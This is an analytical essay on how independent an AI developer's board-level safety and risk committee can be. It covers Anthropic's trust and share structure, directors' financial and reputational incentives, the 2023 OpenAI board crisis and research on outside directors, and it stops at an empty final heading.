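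Bebchuk and Hamdani argued in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that ordinary independence rules fail when a company has a controlling shareholder. The rules aim to separate directors from management, but the controller decides who joins and stays on the board as an independent director. Those directors therefore have good reason to side with the controller when its interests conflict with those of other investors. Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed that public investors should elect some directors, or at least have a strong say in whether they stay, and that those directors should review decisions in which the controller has a conflict. Italy already reserves at least one board seat at each listed company for minority shareholders' nominees.

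Da Lin extended the argument in *Beyond Beholden* (2019). Controllers can also reward co-operative directors, for example with seats at other companies they control, so a director who doesn't fear dismissal may still gain from co-operating.

There are serious objections to Bebchuk and Hamdani's position. Directors with long careers have reputations to protect, and some would resign rather than approve something indefensible. Hamdani's own paper with Zohar Goshen, *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), argues that founders need secure control to pursue plans whose value other investors cannot yet see. A safety-minded founder could make the same argument for an expensive delay. Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, also moved away from Bebchuk and Hamdani's position in 2025. Its courts now apply a strong presumption that a listed company's director is disinterested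 if the board has found them independent under exchange rules, and nomination by an interested person does not by itself count against the director. This presumption applies in lawsuits over conflicted deals, so a board can't rely on it to judge whether a particular director will stand up to the founder over a launch.

The proposed remedy, letting public investors appoint the members, is the larger problem for an AI risk committee. These investors bear only part of the harm from a dangerous release and may want it sooner than the founders do. Their appointments would make the committee independent of the founders but accountable to people who want a higher share price. The power to appoint would have to go to someone who is independent of the founders and has no financial stake in the share price, which is roughly what Anthropic has tried to arrange.

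### Two bodies that elect Anthropic's directors

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes separate share classes that divide control among a trust, the founders and ordinary shareholders.

| Holder | Share class | What its votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
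| Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | F | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% of that vote |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters |

The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, according to a September draft of the prospectus described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The third seat was still open.

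Each founder in the LLC has one vote on how to use the LLC's share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If one founder left, a three-to-three tie would therefore pass the decision to ordinary shareholders. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the LLC for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

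The trust's directors hold four of the seven seats, so they can outvote the others only if all four agree. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, adds that one of the four seats carries extra approval requirements, which leaves the trust free to fill only three on its own. Anyone who has to approve the fourth appointment can therefore influence whether the trust has a majority.

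Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company, although the founders whose votes give it that status choose fewer than half of its directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Without the exemption, an executive could not sit on that committee. Nominating committees commonly suggest who should serve on a board's other committees, so Amodei may have a say in who oversees the company's safety work.

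### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when KSL described it in October 2026. According to Sharma's summary of the filing, its job is to help oversee the safety and security of models. Oversight in that sense does not include a right to block a release or withhold consent.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, management makes the final decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a plan to develop or deploy a model should go ahead. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on these decisions.

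The policy makes one exception, for cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its model would add little risk because other developers' models already create much of the same risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the February 2026 version, says that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the decision is partly based on this argument. Sharma, writing in October, says they must do so if the decision relies heavily on it. The difference matters because management writes the report and could avoid both approvals by presenting the argument as minor. A committee with a clear mandate could resolve this by deciding for itself which reports need approval.

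Under Delaware's general rule, the board sets up its committees and chooses their members unless the company's charter or bylaws say otherwise. If Anthropic follows that rule, the trust's four directors could change the committee's membership by voting together, while the founders' three would need other directors' support. A member who is removed from the board also loses the committee seat. The trust can remove a director it elected, and the founders' votes give them similar power over the other three directors. KSL reports plans for a later move to a staggered board, in which only some directors face election each year. Delaware law ordinarily lets shareholders remove directors of such a board only for misconduct or another cause, which would help protect a committee member who had displeased the people who elected them.

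Two members are very few for this job. Nasdaq requires at least three on an audit committee. If the two disagree, the committee has no majority, and if one withdraws because of a conflict, the other has to question the chief executive alone. They also have to cover weapons, hacking, theft and the use of models inside the company while holding other jobs. The White House Accord, which Anthropic signed, requires it to give an independent board committee a wider task than this. When it does, it could also add members and write down their powers.

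### How far the trust protects the directors

The committee's independence depends heavily on the trust, since only the trust can elect directors without the founders' votes. Critics have doubted for years that the trust could withstand pressure. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a supermajority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. He argued that this threat alone might keep trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked.

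Anthropic had to file the trust agreement when it listed, which addressed part of this criticism. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. But Mowshowitz concludes in thezvi that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

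Employees who have promised their shares to charity may well care more about the mission than ordinary investors do, but they also work for the executives whom the trust is supposed to balance. At OpenAI in November 2023, employees with valuable equity helped to force Altman's return within days. They did so without a formal vote, which Anthropic's employees would have on some important matters.

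The trust's ordinary powers are narrow as well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but their main power is choosing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive. Its four directors presumably could if they all agreed.

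An outside shareholder would find it hard to sue over a suspected breach of the trust agreement. Sharma explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and must keep them until the case ends. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, cites reports of a likely valuation above $2 trillion, so a stake of that size would probably cost more than $100 billion. Someone who first bought shares on the day of the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can each enforce the agreement too, but outsiders would have to rely on one of them to act.

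Defenders see the limits as deliberate. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of Altman's dismissal telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, called stability a key aim in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, but thought a similar crisis was possible. She still supported the attempt to plan for the risks. Frazier calls the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also a gamble on the character of five people.

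A body that uses its power abruptly can damage the cause it exists to protect. According to an academic paper described by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's former directors hurt both investors and their own mission when they dismissed Altman, because he came back and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The case is an imperfect guide, since an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. It still favours Anthropic's approach, in which a trust picks directors slowly and they use ordinary board powers. That approach works only if the directors have a power short of dismissal, such as a right to delay a release, and the committee's published remit gives them no such power.

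### Who chose the trustees

When a trust appoints a company's directors, the trustees' independence matters too, and no stock exchange rule covers it. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Trustees elect their own successors, so the executives' influence should fade. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, is the only one of the original five still serving. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was empty as of the October filing.

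It became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee. But a trustee who might later take a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and the other trustees now know such jobs exist. A rule barring trustees and committee members from working for the company for two or three years after they leave would remove most of that incentive.

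Critics also worry about the trustees' expertise. Two of the original five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had worked on AI safety, and both had left by April 2024. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Mowshowitz describes the present trust as more suited to good governance than to AI safety. Trustees have to recognise a director who could tell a good model test from a poor one, even if they can't test a model themselves.

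The trust's appointments show how hard it can be to establish who chose each director. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Commenters on Stein-Perlman's essay suspected that this majority included Daniela Amodei, the company's president. They believed that her seat had passed to the trust in 2024 and that the trust had not replaced her. If they were right, Anthropic was counting one of its own executives as a trust appointee. The new structure puts her among the directors the founders elect, which makes the current count more credible. Another director, Jay Kreps, left the board in May.

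### Questions that test independence in substance

A board can put these questions to any candidate for a risk committee, and investors can put them to the company.

- Who chose this member, and who can remove them? Anthropic could say which of its two committee members the trust elected. A committee with at least one founder-elected member would depend partly on the people it oversees.
- Did that body make a real choice? Leaving an incumbent in place is much weaker evidence of independence than searching for candidates and rejecting some of them.
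- What does the member share with the executives? Two or more ties of the kind that Hwang and Kim counted should lead to a conversation, though not to automatic exclusion. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, so work there is an obvious place to start.
- What does the member's main employer buy from the company or sell to it? If Narasimhan were to serve on the committee, investors would want to know what Novartis spends on Claude, even if the sum is far below Nasdaq's limit.
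- Could the member take a job at the company afterwards? After Cuéllar's move, Anthropic would need a written bar to answer this convincingly.
- Who remains if this member has to withdraw? On a committee of two, the answer is one person, so Anthropic needs either more members or named substitutes.
- When did the member last oppose a chief executive, and what happened next? A candidate's record on earlier boards can help here, and references from people who lost an argument to them are worth more than references from friends.

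## Dealing with members' personal incentives

Even a member who is independent of the founders has savings, a career and a reputation that her votes on the committee can affect. These interests mostly influence how hard she looks for a problem and how quickly she accepts that management has fixed it. They rarely lead her to cast an openly dishonest vote.

### What a delay costs a member with shares

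Shares are the easiest incentive to measure. In a hypothetical example, a committee member holds $2 million of the company's shares and expects the share price to fall by 3% if a release is delayed by two months. By voting for the delay, she would expect to lose $60,000.

Suppose also, again with invented figures, that the company is worth $100 billion. The release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause $500 billion of damage to people outside the company and make its shares worthless. Two more months would give staff time to remove the danger.

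| Who bears the cost | Delay | Release now (average cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Member with $2 million in shares | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Member with a cash fee of $200,000 a year and no shares | Nothing | $2,000 for each year of lost fees |
| All shareholders together | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| People outside the company | Two months without the model | $5 billion |

Unless those two months are worth a great deal to customers, the delay is clearly better for everyone taken together. The member with shares still does better from the release. Harm to outsiders barely affects how much she stands to lose, because her shares can't fall below zero and shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts. She would lose the same amount if the damage were ten times larger. On these figures, her shares give her a reason to prefer the delay only if the chance of disaster is above 3%.

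A fixed cash fee removes almost all of this pressure. It leaves the member free to consider people outside the company, although it gives her no financial reason to do so.

Real members care about more than money, and a delay may cost them less than the example suggests. The share price could recover once the model ships, and some investors might take a delay as a sign of good management. The loss matters most to a member who plans to sell shares soon.

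### What directors earn and own

Yermack's *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (2004) estimated that outside directors of Fortune 500 companies gained about 11 cents for every $1,000 rise in their company's value, counting their pay, the risk of losing their seat and the chance of winning seats on other boards. Chief executives gain far more, but a typical change in performance (one standard deviation) still changed a director's wealth by about $285,000.

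An earlier draft, Yermack (2002), shows how directors' financial stakes grow. He followed 734 outside directors who joined boards between 1994 and 1996. The median director owned $21,000 of the company's shares at the start and $375,000 by the fifth year. Among those who stayed that long, 8% made more than $1 million from their retainers, including the rise in value of their shares and options. At the tenth of companies with the best stock returns, 45% did. One director of the computer maker Dell made more than $56 million.

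These figures come from the stock market boom of the 1990s, which makes them more relevant to AI companies, whose value can also rise very quickly. They also complicate the 1983 argument by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen that outside directors would monitor managers to protect their own reputations, and that this would work best when companies paid directors little. Yermack found that pay mattered much more than the prospect of other board seats or the threat of removal.

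Anthropic's new policy pays non-employee directors mostly in stock. Financial Express reports that they will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, with the stock awards starting in 2027, and that committee chairs get another $30,000. If the share price did not change, a director who sold nothing would hold $1.3 million in shares after four awards. A 3% fall in the price would then cost her $39,000, more than a third of her annual cash fee.

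Anthropic already pays each of its trustees a fixed $400,000 a year in cash, and they are not allowed to hold its shares. It could pay the members of its safety and risk committee the same way.

Investors usually prefer to pay directors in shares because a director who owns none may be careless with shareholders' money. This reasoning is sound for most board work but weak for decisions in which shareholders can gain while people outside the company bear most of the risk.

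### Investors, customers and patrons

A member's employer may have much more at stake than the member. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, lists Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, among the directors in May 2026. Partners in such firms usually take a share of their funds' profits, so a delay can affect a partner's income even if she personally owns no shares. The funds also have to return money to their own investors eventually, so a stock market listing or a high valuation in a particular year can matter more to them than to a long-term holder.

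Members who work for customers have less predictable interests. The chief executive of a software company that builds on the developer's model may want the next version quickly and worry about losing early access to it. If her company also competes with the developer, she may welcome a delayed launch. A nominating committee therefore has to ask what the member's employer would gain from each decision, as well as how much money passes between the two companies.

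A director's loyalty to whoever appointed her comes partly from gratitude and partly from the wish to keep her seat. In Yermack's data, about 4.6% of directors left in a given year. A director's chance of leaving rose by 3.3 percentage points in a year when the chief executive also left, and it stayed 2 points higher once the chief executive from when she joined had left. A director who helps dismiss a chief executive therefore has some reason to think her own seat will be less secure afterwards, although some of the directors who left may have wanted to go when a friend did.

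### Standing, access and future appointments

A seat on a leading AI company's risk committee brings invitations, early access to unreleased models and conversations that other researchers would envy. Executives can withdraw much of this without removing a member from the committee, for instance by no longer calling to ask her opinion. Academics may feel the loss more than retired bankers, because access helps their research.

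Concern for their reputation can also lead directors to challenge management, since they do not want to have sat on a board that missed a scandal. Masulis (2013), summarising his own research, reports that directors seem to care most about their reputation at the largest companies they serve. They also have the most reason to keep those seats, but he concludes that concern for reputation outweighs the wish to keep them.

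The best evidence on who votes against management comes from China, because listed companies there have been required since 2004 to publish how each independent director votes. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) studies those votes up to 2012. It compares directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies cannot explain the results. It counts abstentions as dissent.

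Younger directors dissented more often than older ones, and well-known directors more often than obscure ones. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, while the chief executives and chairmen of other companies were the least likely. Directors with a social tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared former employer, dissented less often.

Chinese rules allow independent directors two three-year terms. In these split votes, directors dissented 34% of the time on average, and those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second. Jiang and colleagues think first-term directors were trying to please the people who could reappoint them. Dissenters were less likely than their colleagues to be reappointed (45% versus 56%) and more likely to leave before their term ended (11% versus 7%).

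Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had gone along with management, though only the less well-known dissenters clearly benefited. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found no long-run reward for vigilant directors, so even this small gain is uncertain.

These results have limits when applied to an American AI company. Dissent occurred in only about 0.6% of the Chinese board meetings, and its effect depended on publicity. Of the proposals that drew a dissenting vote, 92% passed anyway, but the company's shares typically fell by 2% to 2.6% around the announcement and the regulator almost always investigated. A risk committee at an AI company normally votes in private, so members who object may suffer for it inside the company without getting any credit outside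 it.

### Fear of blame and earlier public positions

Fear of punishment can make directors more willing to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, which also uses board votes in China, found that independent directors opposed management more often after they saw a regulator penalise someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time.

American directors may have less to fear outside the company where things went wrong. *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay* (Ertimur, Ferri and Maber, 2012) studied companies that had backdated share options, meaning they pretended to have granted them on an earlier day when the price was lower. Members of these companies' pay committees lost votes and often their seats, but directors did not suffer in the same way on their other boards.

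Fear of blame could make a committee member at an AI company too cautious or not cautious enough. If someone uses a new model to build a weapon, journalists will ask who approved the release, so a member who mainly fears them may hold back too much. If the committee delays a model, executives will remember the lost sales, and nobody may ever be able to prove that the delay prevented anything, so a member who mainly fears the executives may hold back too little. Both may be tempted not to ask awkward questions, because not knowing about a fault is easier to excuse than choosing to ignore it, although directors' legal duty of oversight limits that excuse.

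Some members also join with a public position to defend. A researcher who has signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development will find it awkward to approve a powerful model, as will someone who has spent years praising the company's caution to admit that it has become careless. A company that excluded everyone with a public opinion would lose many of the people who know the subject best. It is more useful to ask candidates when they last changed their minds in public and what persuaded them.

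### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 shows that directors can suffer serious consequences for challenging management even when they hold no shares. OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members, three of them insiders: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. OpenAI had said that its independent directors held no equity.

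On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recalls, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Other people had a great deal of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had committed roughly $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a seat on its board. Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research team.

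After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which made the threat much easier to carry out. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

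Altman returned four days after the board dismissed him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The employees' share sale later went ahead.

No one can say how many employees signed because of the money. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and the directors had given them little reason to side with the board. But a committee planning a serious objection should at least find out whether a share sale is pending, because many people's savings may depend on its date.

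The two sides still disagree about what the directors were responding to. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. According to her, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. By then Altman had apologised for how he handled a dispute with a former director he did not name, but said he had believed the director was harming OpenAI.

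OpenAI's new board relied on the independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concern about safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the previous directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning major stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. Taylor cited the finding about safety in his reply to Toner.

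These accounts are partly compatible, because directors who think a chief executive misleads them about safety may lose trust in him without objecting to any particular product. The lawyers' criticism of the process is hard to dismiss, since a documented inquiry would have given staff findings to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. But the new directors oversaw the review and OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers treated the evidence about Altman's honesty.

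### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest alternative to paying members in shares is to pay them in cash. The board should fix the fee before a member's term begins, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome vote. But a member who depends on a fee of $400,000 a year may be reluctant to annoy whoever can reappoint her. Cash pay also doesn't remove the incentive created by shares she already owns. She can sell those before joining, or hand them to an independent manager with instructions to sell, because if the manager keeps them, she still knows what she owns.

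If the company insists on giving members shares, it can stop them from selling until several years after they leave. A temporary fall in the share price then matters less, and a member who approves a reckless release will probably still hold her shares when the consequences appear. But deferral doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, because the most she can lose is still the value of her shares, whatever happens to people outside the company.

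Disclosing a member's interests lets colleagues and investors discount her opinion where those interests might bias it. A useful declaration covers her family's holdings, her employer's dealings with the company, any talks about future jobs and her public statements on AI. But colleagues may be too polite to act on it, and the member may feel that she has dealt with a conflict by mentioning it. The company could also publish each member's vote some time after a decision, perhaps with the technical details removed. The Chinese evidence suggests that publicity would earn objectors some credit outside the company, though it might also tempt a few members to object just to impress the public.

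Recusal works when only one member has a conflict of interest, such as a director whose employer sells the company its computer chips. However, if the company pays all four members in its own shares and each withdraws whenever a decision might affect the share price, nobody is left to vote on a major release. The company has to fix a conflict that every member shares by changing how it pays them.

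A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps six years removes the pressure that first-term directors in China seem to have felt. But the company may be stuck with a lazy member for longer. Towards the end of the term, a member will start thinking about her next job, so a ban on working for the company afterwards is most useful then.

Indemnity is a promise by the company to pay a member's legal costs and, in many cases, any damages. Without it, a careful person might refuse to serve, or might vote for the option that seemed least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The promise should be in a contract that continues after the member leaves, because a board the member has angered might otherwise withdraw it. But if fear of penalties makes directors more vigilant, complete protection could make them less vigilant. The company should therefore exclude bad faith and deliberate neglect from the indemnity.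 Indemnity also doesn't protect members from losing their seats or public standing, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

Before the committee considers a particular model, each member can write down what would make her vote no. For example, she might write that she will oppose a release if the external evaluators had less than three weeks with the final version, or if they found a way round the biological weapons safeguards and staff have not fixed it. "Serious safety concerns" would be too vague to help. Members known for their scepticism should also write down what would make them vote yes. If a member later votes contrary to her statement, she should explain why to her colleagues in writing.

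A member's statement of her conditions for a release makes it harder for her to lower her standard when a launch is close and the share price is high. But she may also feel she has to defend the statement, and management may learn to meet the listed conditions while missing a danger that nobody listed. Members should therefore revise their statements every year, but never while a release they cover is awaiting a vote.

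## Balancing knowledge of the company against distance from it

A committee member can set sensible conditions for a release only if she knows which tests matter and how staff might pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Most people who know this learned it by working for the company, one of its rivals or a firm that supplies them, so they often have ties that weaken their independence.

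### Why context and independence pull apart

Much of what a committee needs to know is private and can't be learned from published research on AI safety. It includes how the company trains its newest model, which tests staff abandoned and which team tends to play problems down. Someone who recently worked at the company knows a lot of this, but may also have friends there, shares in the company and old decisions to defend. Someone from a rival understands similar technology, but may still own the rival's shares or owe it confidentiality. An engineer at a supplier may worry about losing the company's next contract.

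Some people have technical knowledge without these ties. When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board, the company pointed to his university research on AI safety and on automated ways of testing how robust models are. But a professor who joins a board still has to learn how that company's staff run their tests.

As a risk committee member learns how the company works, she grows closer to the people who teach her. After a few years she knows whom to call when a report looks odd, but she has also approved a dozen launches and come to like the staff who prepared them. A new member who asks why the company runs its weapons tests on an early version of each model might be told that it has always done so, and three years later she may give a newcomer the same answer.

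### How a strict board can end up knowing less

Executives also choose what to tell directors, and they may tell a friendly board more. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) explains when this happens. Its starting point is that a board both advises the chief executive, which he likes, and monitors him, which he dislikes because directors may overrule him. If they do, he may also lose his staff's respect and become less attractive to other employers. Directors do both jobs better when they know more, and they get most of their knowledge of the company from him.

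The theory runs in four steps:

1. Shareholders elect a board. Its members seldom change, so the chief executive can predict how strict it will be.
2. He learns something about a project that the directors may not know, and decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors gather some information of their own and decide how hard to monitor him. They monitor harder if he has told them more, and if they are more independent.
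4. If the monitoring succeeds, the directors choose the project. Otherwise he chooses it, with the help of their advice, which is better if he has been open with them.

The board's strictness can change his decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gains 10 points from good advice if he keeps control and loses 30 points if he loses control.

| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
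| Chance that it overrules him if he says nothing | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that it overrules him if he tells it everything | 20% | 70% |
| What he gains from better advice by telling | 8 points | 3 points |
| What he loses in control by telling | 3 points | 12 points |
| What he does | Tells | Says nothing |

The strict board overrules the CEO more often than the friendly one (30% versus 20%). But it knows less about the company, so it is more likely to block a sound plan or miss the fault in a bad one. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

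### When the theory applies to a risk committee

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which a company can change. The most important is that directors rely on the chief executive for what they know about the company. If they can also hear from safety staff, internal auditors and external evaluators, they miss less when the chief executive withholds information.

Adams and Ferreira also assume that directors cannot simply punish the CEO for withholding information. They argue that part-time directors may not know what to ask for, so they can't tell whether he withheld anything. This is plausible for a new business plan but less so for a model release, because a charter can list the test results that management must hand over every time.

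For a friendlier board to get more information, the chief executive must also want its advice. A chief executive may value a director's view on a merger, but one at an AI company may think a part-time committee can teach him little about testing models for biological weapons risks. If so, making the committee friendlier would weaken its challenge without getting it much more information.

Finally, the theory assumes that the same people advise and monitor the chief executive. Several European countries divide these roles between a management board and a supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira find that greater independence can harm shareholders under a single board but not under this divided system, because the chief executive can be open with his advisers without giving his monitors information to use against him. They suggest that an audit committee partly separates the two roles. A risk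 committee could too, provided its members do not also advise on strategy. Most members of OpenAI's committee had both roles in 2025, because they also sat on the company's board.

Even if all these assumptions hold, "better" in the theory means better for shareholders. A friendly board that helps the company choose profitable projects could still approve a release that harms other people.

Some evidence also suggests that companies adapt when their boards become more independent. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examines a rule change that forced some US companies to add independent directors. The gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at those companies, and what management disclosed also changed to some extent. The results suggest that a company can adjust its openness to suit its board, so executives will not necessarily withhold information.

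### Evidence from companies that had to add outsiders

The effect of outside directors is hard to measure because companies in trouble often change their boards. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) addresses this problem by using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed US companies to have fully independent audit committees. In 2000, 36% of the companies studied did not meet that standard and presumably had to add outsiders however well they were doing. The paper estimates that the requirement raised the share of outside directors on those companies' boards by about 11 percentage points by 2005.

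They then used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to separate companies that outsiders could easily understand from those that they could not. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts covered it, the analysts disagreed and their forecasts turned out badly wrong.

| Estimated effect of a 10-point rise in the share of outside directors | Companies that are easy to understand | Companies that are hard to understand |
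|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | Up 2.9 points | Down 3.9 points |
| Market value relative to assets | Up 19% | Down 31% |

Across all companies the two effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why earlier studies found so little effect. Boards seem to have known about the problem, because in 1996 the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points lower at the companies that were hardest to understand than at the easiest. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to 2 points.

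These numbers come from an early draft, but the published version, Duchin and colleagues (2010), reports effects in the same directions. Effects this large are hard to believe. The average board had ten members, so a 10-point rise is about one seat, and one new director is unlikely to reduce a company's value by almost a third. The period also began as the dot-com bubble burst, which may have hurt hard-to-understand companies more than others for reasons unrelated to their boards.

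The study's measure concerns earnings, so an AI company would not necessarily fall in the hard group. Analysts could agree closely on Anthropic's profits for the next quarter while knowing almost nothing about its tests for dangerous capabilities. The reasoning that outsiders help when they can find out what they need to know, and may do damage when they can't, still applies to AI companies. The study does not cover whether the outsiders made anyone safer.

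### Independent and expert boards in the financial crisis

Research on banks is more relevant to risk committees. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis, partly because they raised more new capital from investors, which diluted existing shareholders but gave lenders more protection.

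This looks like a failure only from the shareholders' point of view. A bank with more capital is less likely to collapse and need rescuing, so independent directors may have done what the public would have wanted. A risk committee at an AI company that delayed a dangerous release could also look bad in a study of stock returns.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood how much shareholders stood to gain from those risks, or banks that already wanted to take risks may have looked for directors who understood complex products. At an AI company, a member who knows machine learning well might spot more dangers or feel more comfortable accepting them,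 and her incentives would probably influence which she did.

In their survey of board research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that a company's situation influences both whom it appoints and what the directors then do, so many findings partly reflect how companies choose directors. *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them* (2017) adds that researchers can see who sits on a board but not how its members reach decisions. The chief executive may decide everything on one board, while the members of another argue until they agree. Nobody has randomly assigned informed and independent directors to AI companies, so a board designing a committee has to rely more on reasoning than on measured results.

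### Seeing a flaw and pressing it

A committee member stops a dangerous flaw only if she sees it and then presses management until they fix it. One way to reason about the trade-off is therefore to multiply the chance that she sees the flaw by the chance that she then keeps pressing. The figures below are invented and assume the committee has enough authority for pressing to work.

| Member | Chance of seeing the flaw | Chance of pressing it | Chance of stopping it |
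|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Outsider | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Outsider with expert staff | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The insider and the outsider are about equally unlikely to stop the flaw, the insider because of a lower chance of pressing management and the outsider because she sees less. With expert staff, the outsider sees twice as much. She is slightly less likely to press because she and her staff now work more closely with the company, but she is still far more likely to stop the flaw than the insider or an outsider without expert staff.

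The chance of stopping a flaw is the chance of seeing it multiplied by the chance of objecting to it, so a committee gains most by improving whichever is lower. Raising the outsider's chance of seeing a flaw by 0.1 adds 0.09 to her chance of stopping it. The same improvement adds only 0.03 for the insider, who already sees most flaws but usually keeps quiet about them. A board should therefore identify its committee's weakness before spending money to fix it, since another technical briefing will do little for a committee of former employees who rarely object.

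The calculation treats the two chances as separate, but Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests they may be linked. If executives tell a demanding outsider less, and her chance of seeing the flaw drops from 0.3 to 0.2, her chance of stopping it falls to 0.18 and the insider does better. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A member who objects to everything scores 1 for pressing, but she will hold up many harmless models, and executives will soon stop taking her seriously.

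### Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee

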